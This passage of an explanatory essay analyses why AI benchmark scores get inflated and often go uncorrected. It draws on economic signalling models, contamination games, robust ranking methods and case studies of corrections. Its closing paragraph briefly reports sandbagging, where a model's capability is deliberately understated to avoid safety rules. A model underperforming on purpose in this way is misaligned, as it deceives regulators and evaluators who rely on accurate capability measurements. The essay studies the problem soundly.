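(1 − β)² + β²b²

The first term is the error from giving real differences in capability too little weight. The second comes from rewarding skill at gaming.

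A naive user looks at data from before anyone gamed the score, when b was zero, and gives the score a weight of 1. Developers respond by gaming it, which raises b to 1, and the user's error becomes as large as if they had ignored the score.

A more careful user keeps estimating the best weight from new data but takes the current amount of gaming as given. The best weight is then 1/(1 + b²). This settles down when developers expect the weight that the user chooses, so that b equals β and

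β³ + β = 1

which gives a weight of about 0.68.

A user who can commit to a weight in advance knows that b will follow β, and so minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴. The solution satisfies

2β³ + β = 1

which gives about 0.59.

| Choice of weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commit in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keep re-estimating | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trust data from before gaming | 1 | 1.00 |

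A weight of 0.68 is best for the existing data, but a slightly lower weight would be better overall. It would perform almost as well on that data, and it would make the score more informative by giving developers less reason to game it.

The commitment is hard to keep because a weight of 0.59 reduces gaming, and new data would then support a weight of 0.74. A user who keeps updating the weight to fit new data will eventually return to 0.68. Small buyers can't gain from committing at all, because no developer changes its training to suit one small customer. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the higher weight, here 0.68. A large government buyer or the publisher of a widely read index might have enough influence to benefit from committing to the lower one.

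They also suggest reducing the weight most for the data that are easiest to manipulate. An index could give public tests less weight than hidden or newly written ones, even if both have predicted capability equally well in the past.

The result depends on gaming being worthless to the user and on some developers being better at it than others. If all were equally good at it, gaming would add the same amount to every score, and the user could subtract it. But a developer that is good at preparing models for tests may also be good at adapting them to customers' work. If m is 1 and this skill makes up more than 38% of what the user wants to reward, the user should commit to a higher weight than constant re-estimating would lead to, not a lower one.

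A high weight can also make sense if preparing for the test produces real improvements. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a benchmark designer who weights items to encourage useful work, given the developer's costs and the risk the developer bears from noisy scores.

### How many tasks would a developer have to game?

Some methods don't estimate how inflated any score is, but still help users decide how much to trust a ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. The paper compares this to bribing voters in an election, where the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

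Whether a partial correction is worthwhile depends on how the leaderboard combines task scores. Suppose a model's average score over the 57 subjects of MMLU is 3 points behind the leader's, a total gap of 171 points. If its four weakest subjects are at 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, raising all four to 100% adds 210 points and puts it in first place.

A ranking by mean win rate is harder to game than one by mean score. A model's win rate on a task is the share of models it matches or beats, so a perfect score counts no more than a narrow first place. A model that already beats most of the others on a task can gain little by training on it.

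Gordienko and colleagues did the calculation for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beats or ties each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

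Models near the top need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%), including the current leader, could rank first after training on five subjects or fewer if the leaderboard used average scores. If it used mean win rate, only the current leader could.

Under mean win rate, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. Stanford University's HELM project used mean win rate at first but switched to average scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard, partly for this reason.

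The calculation assumes that training raises a model's score on the chosen tasks to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues describe these assumptions as favourable to the developer, since real training may help less or harm other skills. But training on one task can also improve others, so a developer might need fewer tasks than the table suggests. Leaks also tend to expose many tasks at once. A developer that accidentally trains on the whole MMLU file has trained on all 57 subjects, so a high task count in the table offers little protection against such a leak.

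### Rankings that tolerate a stated number of bad records

When Khosravi and Huo claim that one model leads another, they add that the claim holds unless someone corrupted more than a stated number of records. A record is one comparison between the two models, such as a vote on Chatbot Arena or a test question that both answered.

They calculate the number by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the first model. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 10% after each win and shrinks by 10% after each loss. If the first model is no better than the second, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

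Suppose the first model wins 600 comparisons and loses 400. The gambler ends up with about $3.4 million, which is strong evidence that the model is better. Each forged win multiplied the money by at most 1.1, and dividing $3.4 million by 1.1 126 times still leaves more than the $20 target, so the claim holds up even if 126 votes were forged. Changing a real loss into a win multiplies the money by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so the claim holds up against only 60 altered votes. If the developer had picked the model from 27 private variants, the target would rise from $20 to $540, and the claim would hold up against only 91 forged votes.

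In 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, but a claim about a close pair withstood about 200. Khosravi and Huo also simulated attacks on pairs where the promoted model was slightly worse. After a burst of 400 forged votes, ordinary confidence intervals supported the wrong order every time, while Khosravi and Huo's method did so in about 1% of cases.

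Fixed tests can also support strong claims. On MMLU, claims about clearly separated small models would hold with up to about 700 to 1,100 contaminated questions. Claims about the leading models are much weaker. Khosravi and Huo examined leading models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once, they couldn't confirm which of the top two was better on any benchmark. The strongest claim within a top five was that o3 beat GPT-5 on the mathematics test Omni-MATH, and it would hold with only up to 7 contaminated questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the six best models scored from 72.8% to 76.8%, and the method couldn't confirm that any of them was better than another.

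If a small amount of corruption could change the ranking, a buyer can treat the models as tied and choose by price or speed. If it would take a large amount, the buyer can trust the ranking only if that much corruption is unlikely. This can't be assumed, because one person with many accounts can cast hundreds of votes, and Baidu's ERNIE could reproduce about four-fifths of GSM8K.

### Should evaluators leave the scores alone?

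Corrections make it harder to follow progress over time, which is one argument for leaving scores alone. After METR revised its tasks and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, old and new results were no longer directly comparable. But raw scores show the right trend only if inflation stays constant, and it may grow as a test gets older and more of its answers reach the training data. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and the raw scores can't show how much of that was real progress. Evaluators can link old and new results by running some older models on both versions of a test.

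Adjusted scores can also look more precise than they are. For ERNIE on GSM8K, different assumptions about the leaked questions gave scores from 17.2% to 91.2%. An evaluator who published only one of those numbers would hide the uncertainty. Publishing the range is better, although ranges are harder to rank.

The most serious objection is that inflation may move to sources that nobody checks. If a leaderboard penalises leaks, developers may turn to targeted training, and this substitution can make a partial correction harmful. The shift need not be deliberate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers who learn from errors in their score predictions which investments raise scores fastest. If the simulated benchmark also rewards different skills from the ones customers need, scores rise above customer satisfaction. Real developers could learn in the same way which kinds of preparation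 a correction misses.

Ganhotra's proposed rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", answers some of these objections. Every score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain and what they did to limit leaks. The record would also state the remaining uncertainty and give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same record for companies' internal tests. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but gave no results for other companies' models and no details of what the test contained.

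Publishing both scores keeps the old series intact, and the gap between them gives readers some idea of how much the correction matters. The corrected score can still mislead. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan which found that models did far better on the programming problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Part of that difference may be because common problems are easier.

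An audit trail also has to be detailed enough for others to use. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-bench audits without saying which tasks were faulty. If OpenAI had identified those tasks, outsiders could have calculated scores without them. But publishing a test's unstated requirements lets developers train on them, so this is safest when the test is about to be repaired or retired.

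The buyer comparing models A and B would see A ahead by 2 points on the raw scores and B ahead by 4 on the scores corrected for leaks. The audit trail would also show that nobody had checked for targeted training. The buyer would then know that the choice depends on an incomplete correction, and that a trial of both models on the company's own code is more likely to be worth its cost.

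## Why distorted scores are often left uncorrected

Distorted scores may go uncorrected even when a correction would be worth far more to users as a group than the work it takes. Economists have long studied a similar problem in company accounts, where managers overstate their profits and investors know it. Their models, along with newer models of AI benchmarks themselves, help explain why inflated benchmark scores persist.

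### Inflation that readers already expect

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed why managers may inflate profits even when investors aren't fooled. In his model, managers can raise this year's profits at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors can't observe this, but they can work out how much of it is in the managers' interest, and they subtract that amount from the reported profits. If a manager reported honestly, investors would still subtract the usual amount and so undervalue the firm.

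Stein's managers keep going until the last extra dollar this year costs the company

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the discount rate, π is the share of their stock that managers sell this year, and α measures how strongly this year's profits change forecasts of later ones. With r at 10%, π at 20% and α at 0.3, the last dollar costs $2.20. Managers who sold no stock would stop at $1.10, where the trade just breaks even.

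A simpler one-period version, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, sets out for students, carries over easily to benchmarks. Suppose that inflating a score by b points costs a developer kb²/2. Each extra point on the score raises readers' estimate of the model's capability by β points, where β is less than 1 because readers know that scores are noisy. If each point on that estimate is worth x to the developer, its best choice is

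b = βx/k

Suppose two developers have models with capabilities of 70 and 68. For both, x is $1 million, β is 0.8 and k is $0.2 million. Each spends $1.6 million to add 4 points, and they publish scores of 74 and 72. Readers who know all this subtract 4 points from both scores and get the gap and the order right, but the developers have wasted $3.2 million between them.

Neither developer can stop inflating its scores on its own. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, relative to a world where no developer inflates and readers take scores at face value.

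| | Developer adds nothing | Developer adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Readers subtract nothing | 0 | +1.6 |
| Readers subtract 4 points | −3.2 | −1.6 |

The developer is $1.6 million better off if it inflates its scores, whatever readers do. Stein compares the managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer honest scores, but they can't last, because if readers trusted the scores, a developer would gain by misleading them.

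If benchmarks worked like this, an adjusted score would give readers no new information, and nobody would pay for one. The model also predicts more inflation on better tests, since b rises with β. Stein similarly argues that start-ups have less reason to inflate their current profits, because those profits are a poor guide to their future.

It is hard to check how often this happens, even in companies. Stein warned that managers tend to cut the investments that show up least clearly in accounts, and *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) notes that large-scale evidence of serious harm to companies is still limited. The same problem applies to benchmarks, because inflation shared by all models is hard to detect.

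But when the inflation was measured, on GSM1k and in Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro, some models' scores fell far more than others'. This doesn't fit the idea that readers had already subtracted the inflation, because no single deduction would have been right for every model.

### When readers don't know who inflates most

Readers could still subtract the right amount from each score if they knew how much each developer gained from a high one. In a model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), investors lack this kind of knowledge. They don't know how much a manager cares about the share price, so they can correct only for the average bias (summarised in Nguyen 2015, *Reporting Bias*).

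For benchmarks, this means that x varies between developers and readers don't know its value for any one of them. The differences in inflation then act as extra noise, and readers give the score a weight of

β = V/(V + N + β²σ²/k²)

V is the variance of capability among models, N is the variance of ordinary noise, and σ² is the variance of x. In the example with two developers, if V is 16 and N is 4, β is 0.8 when σ is zero. If x still averages $1 million but has a standard deviation of $0.5 million, β falls to about 0.70 and the average inflation falls to about 3.5 points.

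Now suppose that the developer of the better model values each point at $0.5 million and its rival values each point at $1.5 million. The developer of the better model adds 1.7 points to its score of 70, and the rival adds 5.2 to its 68. After readers subtract 3.5 from both, the scores are about 68 and 70, so the weaker model ranks higher. Here β also equals the share of variation in capability that scores explain, so uncertainty about developers' motives has reduced that share from 80% to 70%.

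A developer that inflates its score less than others do is worse off because of their inflation, since readers deduct more from its score than it added. Smith points out that this developer also minds least, because it cares least about the score. An adjusted score would be useful in this situation because it would show which developers had inflated their scores most.

The problem gets worse as scores become more important. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ both in their natural behaviour and in their skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, what they do reveals more about their gaming and less about their natural behaviour. In the example, doubling what every developer gains from a point would raise average inflation from 3.5 points to 5.7 and cut the explained share from 70% to 57%. A test that helps a few researchers choose between models may therefore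 become less useful to them once investors follow it and raise the stakes. Giving manipulable scores less weight, as Frankel and Kartik recommend in their work on credit scores and school tests, lowers the stakes and so limits this effect.

Higher stakes don't always have this result. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which suggests that wealthier students had prepared more. Yet the entrance exam scores better predicted how students did at university. Perhaps the preparation taught students something useful, or those who prepared hardest also worked hardest later. Targeted training could likewise make benchmark scores more informative if what the models learn carries over to customers' work.

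### The cost of abstaining alone

Some developers don't set out to inflate their scores but see no reason to be the only ones without inflated scores. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, a family of French-English models trained at Inria, a French public research institute. The team decided not to remove test questions from its training data because it was going to compare its models with closed ones and with open ones whose developers hadn't removed many.

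Their paper turns the dilemma into a game. Each developer chooses a level of contamination c, from 0 for none to 1 for training only on benchmark data. With some symbols changed, its payoff is

m(c − c̄) − ac − Dp(c) − g

where c̄ is the average level among its rivals. The first term is the gain from scoring better than they do. The second is the direct cost, because training on test questions makes the model somewhat worse at other things. The third is the expected penalty, with p(c) the chance of detection and D the damage if it happens. The last is a fixed cost g, which a developer pays only if c is above zero.

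A developer that abstains gets −mc̄. Contamination changes its payoff by

(m − a)c − Dp(c) − g

and c̄ has dropped out, so the best choice doesn't depend on what rivals do. If m is no larger than a, the developer should abstain. Otherwise it should increase c until a little more contamination adds as much to the expected penalty as it brings in,

D × p′(c) = m − a

and then check that the total gain at that level covers g.

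For example, let m be 10, a be 4, D be 10, g be 0.5 and p(c) be c². The equation becomes 20c = 6, so the best level is 0.3, with a 9% chance of detection. The gain is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 before the fixed cost and 0.4 after it. The payoffs are:

| | Developer abstains | Developer chooses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals abstain | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rivals choose 0.3 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

If all the developers had abstained, each would have had a payoff of zero. Instead they all contaminate and end up with −2.6 each, because their relative gains cancel out and only the downsides of contamination remain.

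Even a modest improvement in detection can change the outcome. If p(c) becomes c^1.5, the chance of catching a developer at c = 0.3 rises from 9% to 16%.

| Change | Best level above zero | Gain before fixed cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | contaminate |
| Better detection | 0.16 | 0.32 | abstain |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | abstain |
| Direct cost raised to 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | abstain |

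In each of the last three rows, the gain no longer covers the fixed cost of 0.5, so contamination drops from 0.30 to zero instead of shrinking gradually.

The equation gives the developer's best level of contamination only if p(c), the chance of detection, rises faster and faster as contamination grows. Godey and colleagues don't discuss the shape of p(c). If it rises quickly at first and then levels off, the equation gives the worst level, and the developer will choose either no contamination or as much as possible.

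The game also treats all developers alike, but outsiders can search an open developer's training data and not a closed one's. Suppose the better detection in the table applies only to open developers. Open developers then abstain, while their closed rivals stay at 0.3. An open developer whose rivals are all closed gets −3.0, which is worse than when everyone contaminated.

Godey and colleagues think m is probably larger than a in practice, because the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than good writing. They didn't measure either number, but one of their experiments gives a rough idea of both. They trained versions of their models on the test questions themselves, and these reached competitive scores while writing only moderately worse, which suggests that contamination does little direct harm. However, even when test questions made up to 75% of the training mix, the models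 beat other open models by only a reasonable margin, so the gain from contamination may level off.

Contamination can also happen without anyone choosing it. Developers use automatic filters to pick good training text from the web, and Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions among 99,965 ordinary documents to see how four such filters would rank them. The filter used for the open model OLMo 2 ranked every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would make any such leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data. A rough search found 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's data and 1% in the data for its predecessor, which used a different filter. A team that adopts a filter because it raises scores has little reason to investigate why it does.

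### Who pays for benchmarks and corrections

Someone other than the developer could correct the score, but would have to pay for the work while everyone else benefited. The company choosing between two coding models in the earlier example would gain $7,000 from a correction that cost $10,000. Ten such companies would gain $70,000 in total, but none would pay for the correction alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish the result.

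Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the same reasoning to producers of benchmarks. A producer that receives only a fraction of a benchmark's value to society stops investing when

fraction received × value of the last improvement = cost of the last improvement

If spending I thousand dollars on checking and renewing a benchmark is worth 20√I thousand dollars to its users combined, the best budget is $100,000. A producer that receives a fifth of the value would spend only $4,000.

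The gap may widen as models improve, because only the hardest questions still distinguish between them and few experts can write those. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The professionals earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. As a recruiter, micro1 has an interest in the conclusion that this labour is scarce and valuable.

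Checking is often weak, as one would expect if nobody gets its full benefit. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure.

Much of the money for benchmarks comes from companies with a stake in the results. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Google DeepMind funded the study by Ho and colleagues, and Arena depends on income from paid evaluations. Investors add to the pressure on developers to score well. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a loop in which investors fund developers with high scores, which makes high scores even more valuable.

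None of this shows that a funder changed a result, but a funder can also benefit from the choice of what to test. Esposito and Zhang represent this as

weight of a question = original weight + λ × effort × advantage

where effort is what a company spends on influence, advantage is how well the question suits its models, and λ is how open the design process is to influence. A company has more reason to try when scores matter more and when λ is higher.

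A model's rank can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and model B scores 75 and 88. With equal weights, B leads by 81.5 to 80. If coding counts for 60%, A leads by 82 to 80.2. Every score is accurate, so checking for leaks or cheating would find nothing wrong. The weights can also affect what developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models leaderboard competition, and in that model giving a skill more weight makes it more profitable to improve.

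### Users who need only a shortlist

Perhaps few people demand corrections because few need them. A company that uses scores to pick five models to test itself loses little if one score is 3 points too high. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* assumes in its simulation, partly based on interviews with practitioners, that customers weigh published scores against their own experience.

Usage data are consistent with this. Raman and colleagues compared Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text. A model 150 points behind would lose about 70% of its votes against the leader, so people do use models that score well below the top. Picking the best of 27 private variants adds only 13 to 22 points through luck, which would seldom move a model on or off a shortlist that wide.

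Usage has also spread out among developers. Raman and colleagues calculate the effective number of developers as 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. This number grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. The leading model's margin over the tenth-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. When models are this close, a little inflation can easily change the ranking, but choosing the wrong model also does the user less harm.

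These figures don't show why people chose the models they did. Price may matter more than quality, good models would attract users even if nobody published scores, and software chooses the model for some OpenRouter traffic. Indifference to distorted scores is reasonable only for people who can test models themselves, which regulators, investors and journalists mostly can't do.

### Who made the corrections

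If the costs and benefits described so far matter, corrections should come mainly from people with a private reason to make them, or with money that doesn't depend on the result. The cases broadly fit:

| Who made the correction | Examples | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of tested models | OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | best scores had passed 80%, so the tests were less useful for showing progress |
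| Seller of a rival test or product | Cursor's rerun and Datacurve's check of SWE-bench Pro | doubts about public tests make its own more attractive |
| Owner of the benchmark | Arena's style adjustment, Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath, Scale AI's work on SWE-Bench Pro V2 | a discredited test loses its users |
| Academics | the rebuilt ImageNet, train-before-test | publication |
| Public bodies and evaluation groups | reviews of cheating by CAISI, AISI and METR | judging danger requires accurate levels |

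The timing of OpenAI's criticism fits the contamination game. A developer loses little by criticising a benchmark once it can no longer gain much of a lead on it. By advising everyone to stop using the test, it also avoids being the only one to abstain. A more innocent explanation is that an audit finds the most faulty tasks once models solve most of the sound ones, because faulty tasks then account for a large share of the remaining failures.

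Poolside, Cursor and the Soofi S consortium all made corrections that counted against their own models, though the consortium did so only after outsiders noticed its mistake. These developers may value their reputation more than a few benchmark points.

This pattern appears in about a dozen cases. Somebody checked the benchmark in all of them, so they can't show why nobody checked other benchmarks.

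### Disclosure, independent funding and penalties

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its effect depends on what developers disclose. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) distinguishes between information about a company's true value and information about its managers' incentives. When investors know more about the value, they rely less on the company's accounts, and the accounts become less biased. Knowing more about the incentives increases the bias, because investors then respond more strongly to each reported dollar.

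In the example with two developers, average inflation would fall from 3.5 points to about 2.9 if independent trials halved the variance of readers' prior beliefs about capability. If readers instead learned exactly how much each developer valued the score, average inflation would rise to 4 points. The scores would still become more informative, because readers could subtract the right amount of inflation from each, but developers would waste more money on inflating them.

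Outsiders also need enough detail to repeat a test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers rarely provide the code and setup needed to check results, especially for proprietary models. Esposito and Zhang, like Truong and colleagues, would keep the questions in current use secret. They would publish a benchmark's methods, its evaluators' qualifications and its checks for contamination, but this information wouldn't reveal errors in individual questions.

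Independent funding addresses the problem that nobody wants to pay for audits that benefit everyone. Governments could pay for them, or companies could contribute to a common fund that none of them controls. Evaluators would still need access to the models, which developers can refuse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* mentions proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluators, covering model access, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

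Spending more on secret tests wouldn't necessarily make scores more useful. In the paper's simulation, hiding a benchmark's questions and their weighting brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on a few. Hiding the questions changed how much credit each skill received, and on those few benchmarks the new mix matched customers' needs less well. The simulation's designers chose those needs by hand, so the result shows only that this could happen.

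Large enough penalties work in the contamination game, but they require proof. Evaluators can rarely prove contamination in a closed model, so the penalties would fall mainly on open developers, including honest ones. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, each honest developer would lose 1.0 on average under the doubled penalty of 20, which is twice the fixed cost of contaminating. Some developers would also switch to targeted training.

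Godey and colleagues also suggest reducing the reward for contamination, by designing tests on which contamination helps less or does more damage to the rest of the model. But where a high score brings stricter regulation, developers may have an incentive to score low. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately understates what its model can do, for instance to avoid safety rules. Correcting such a score for inflation would make it even less accurate.
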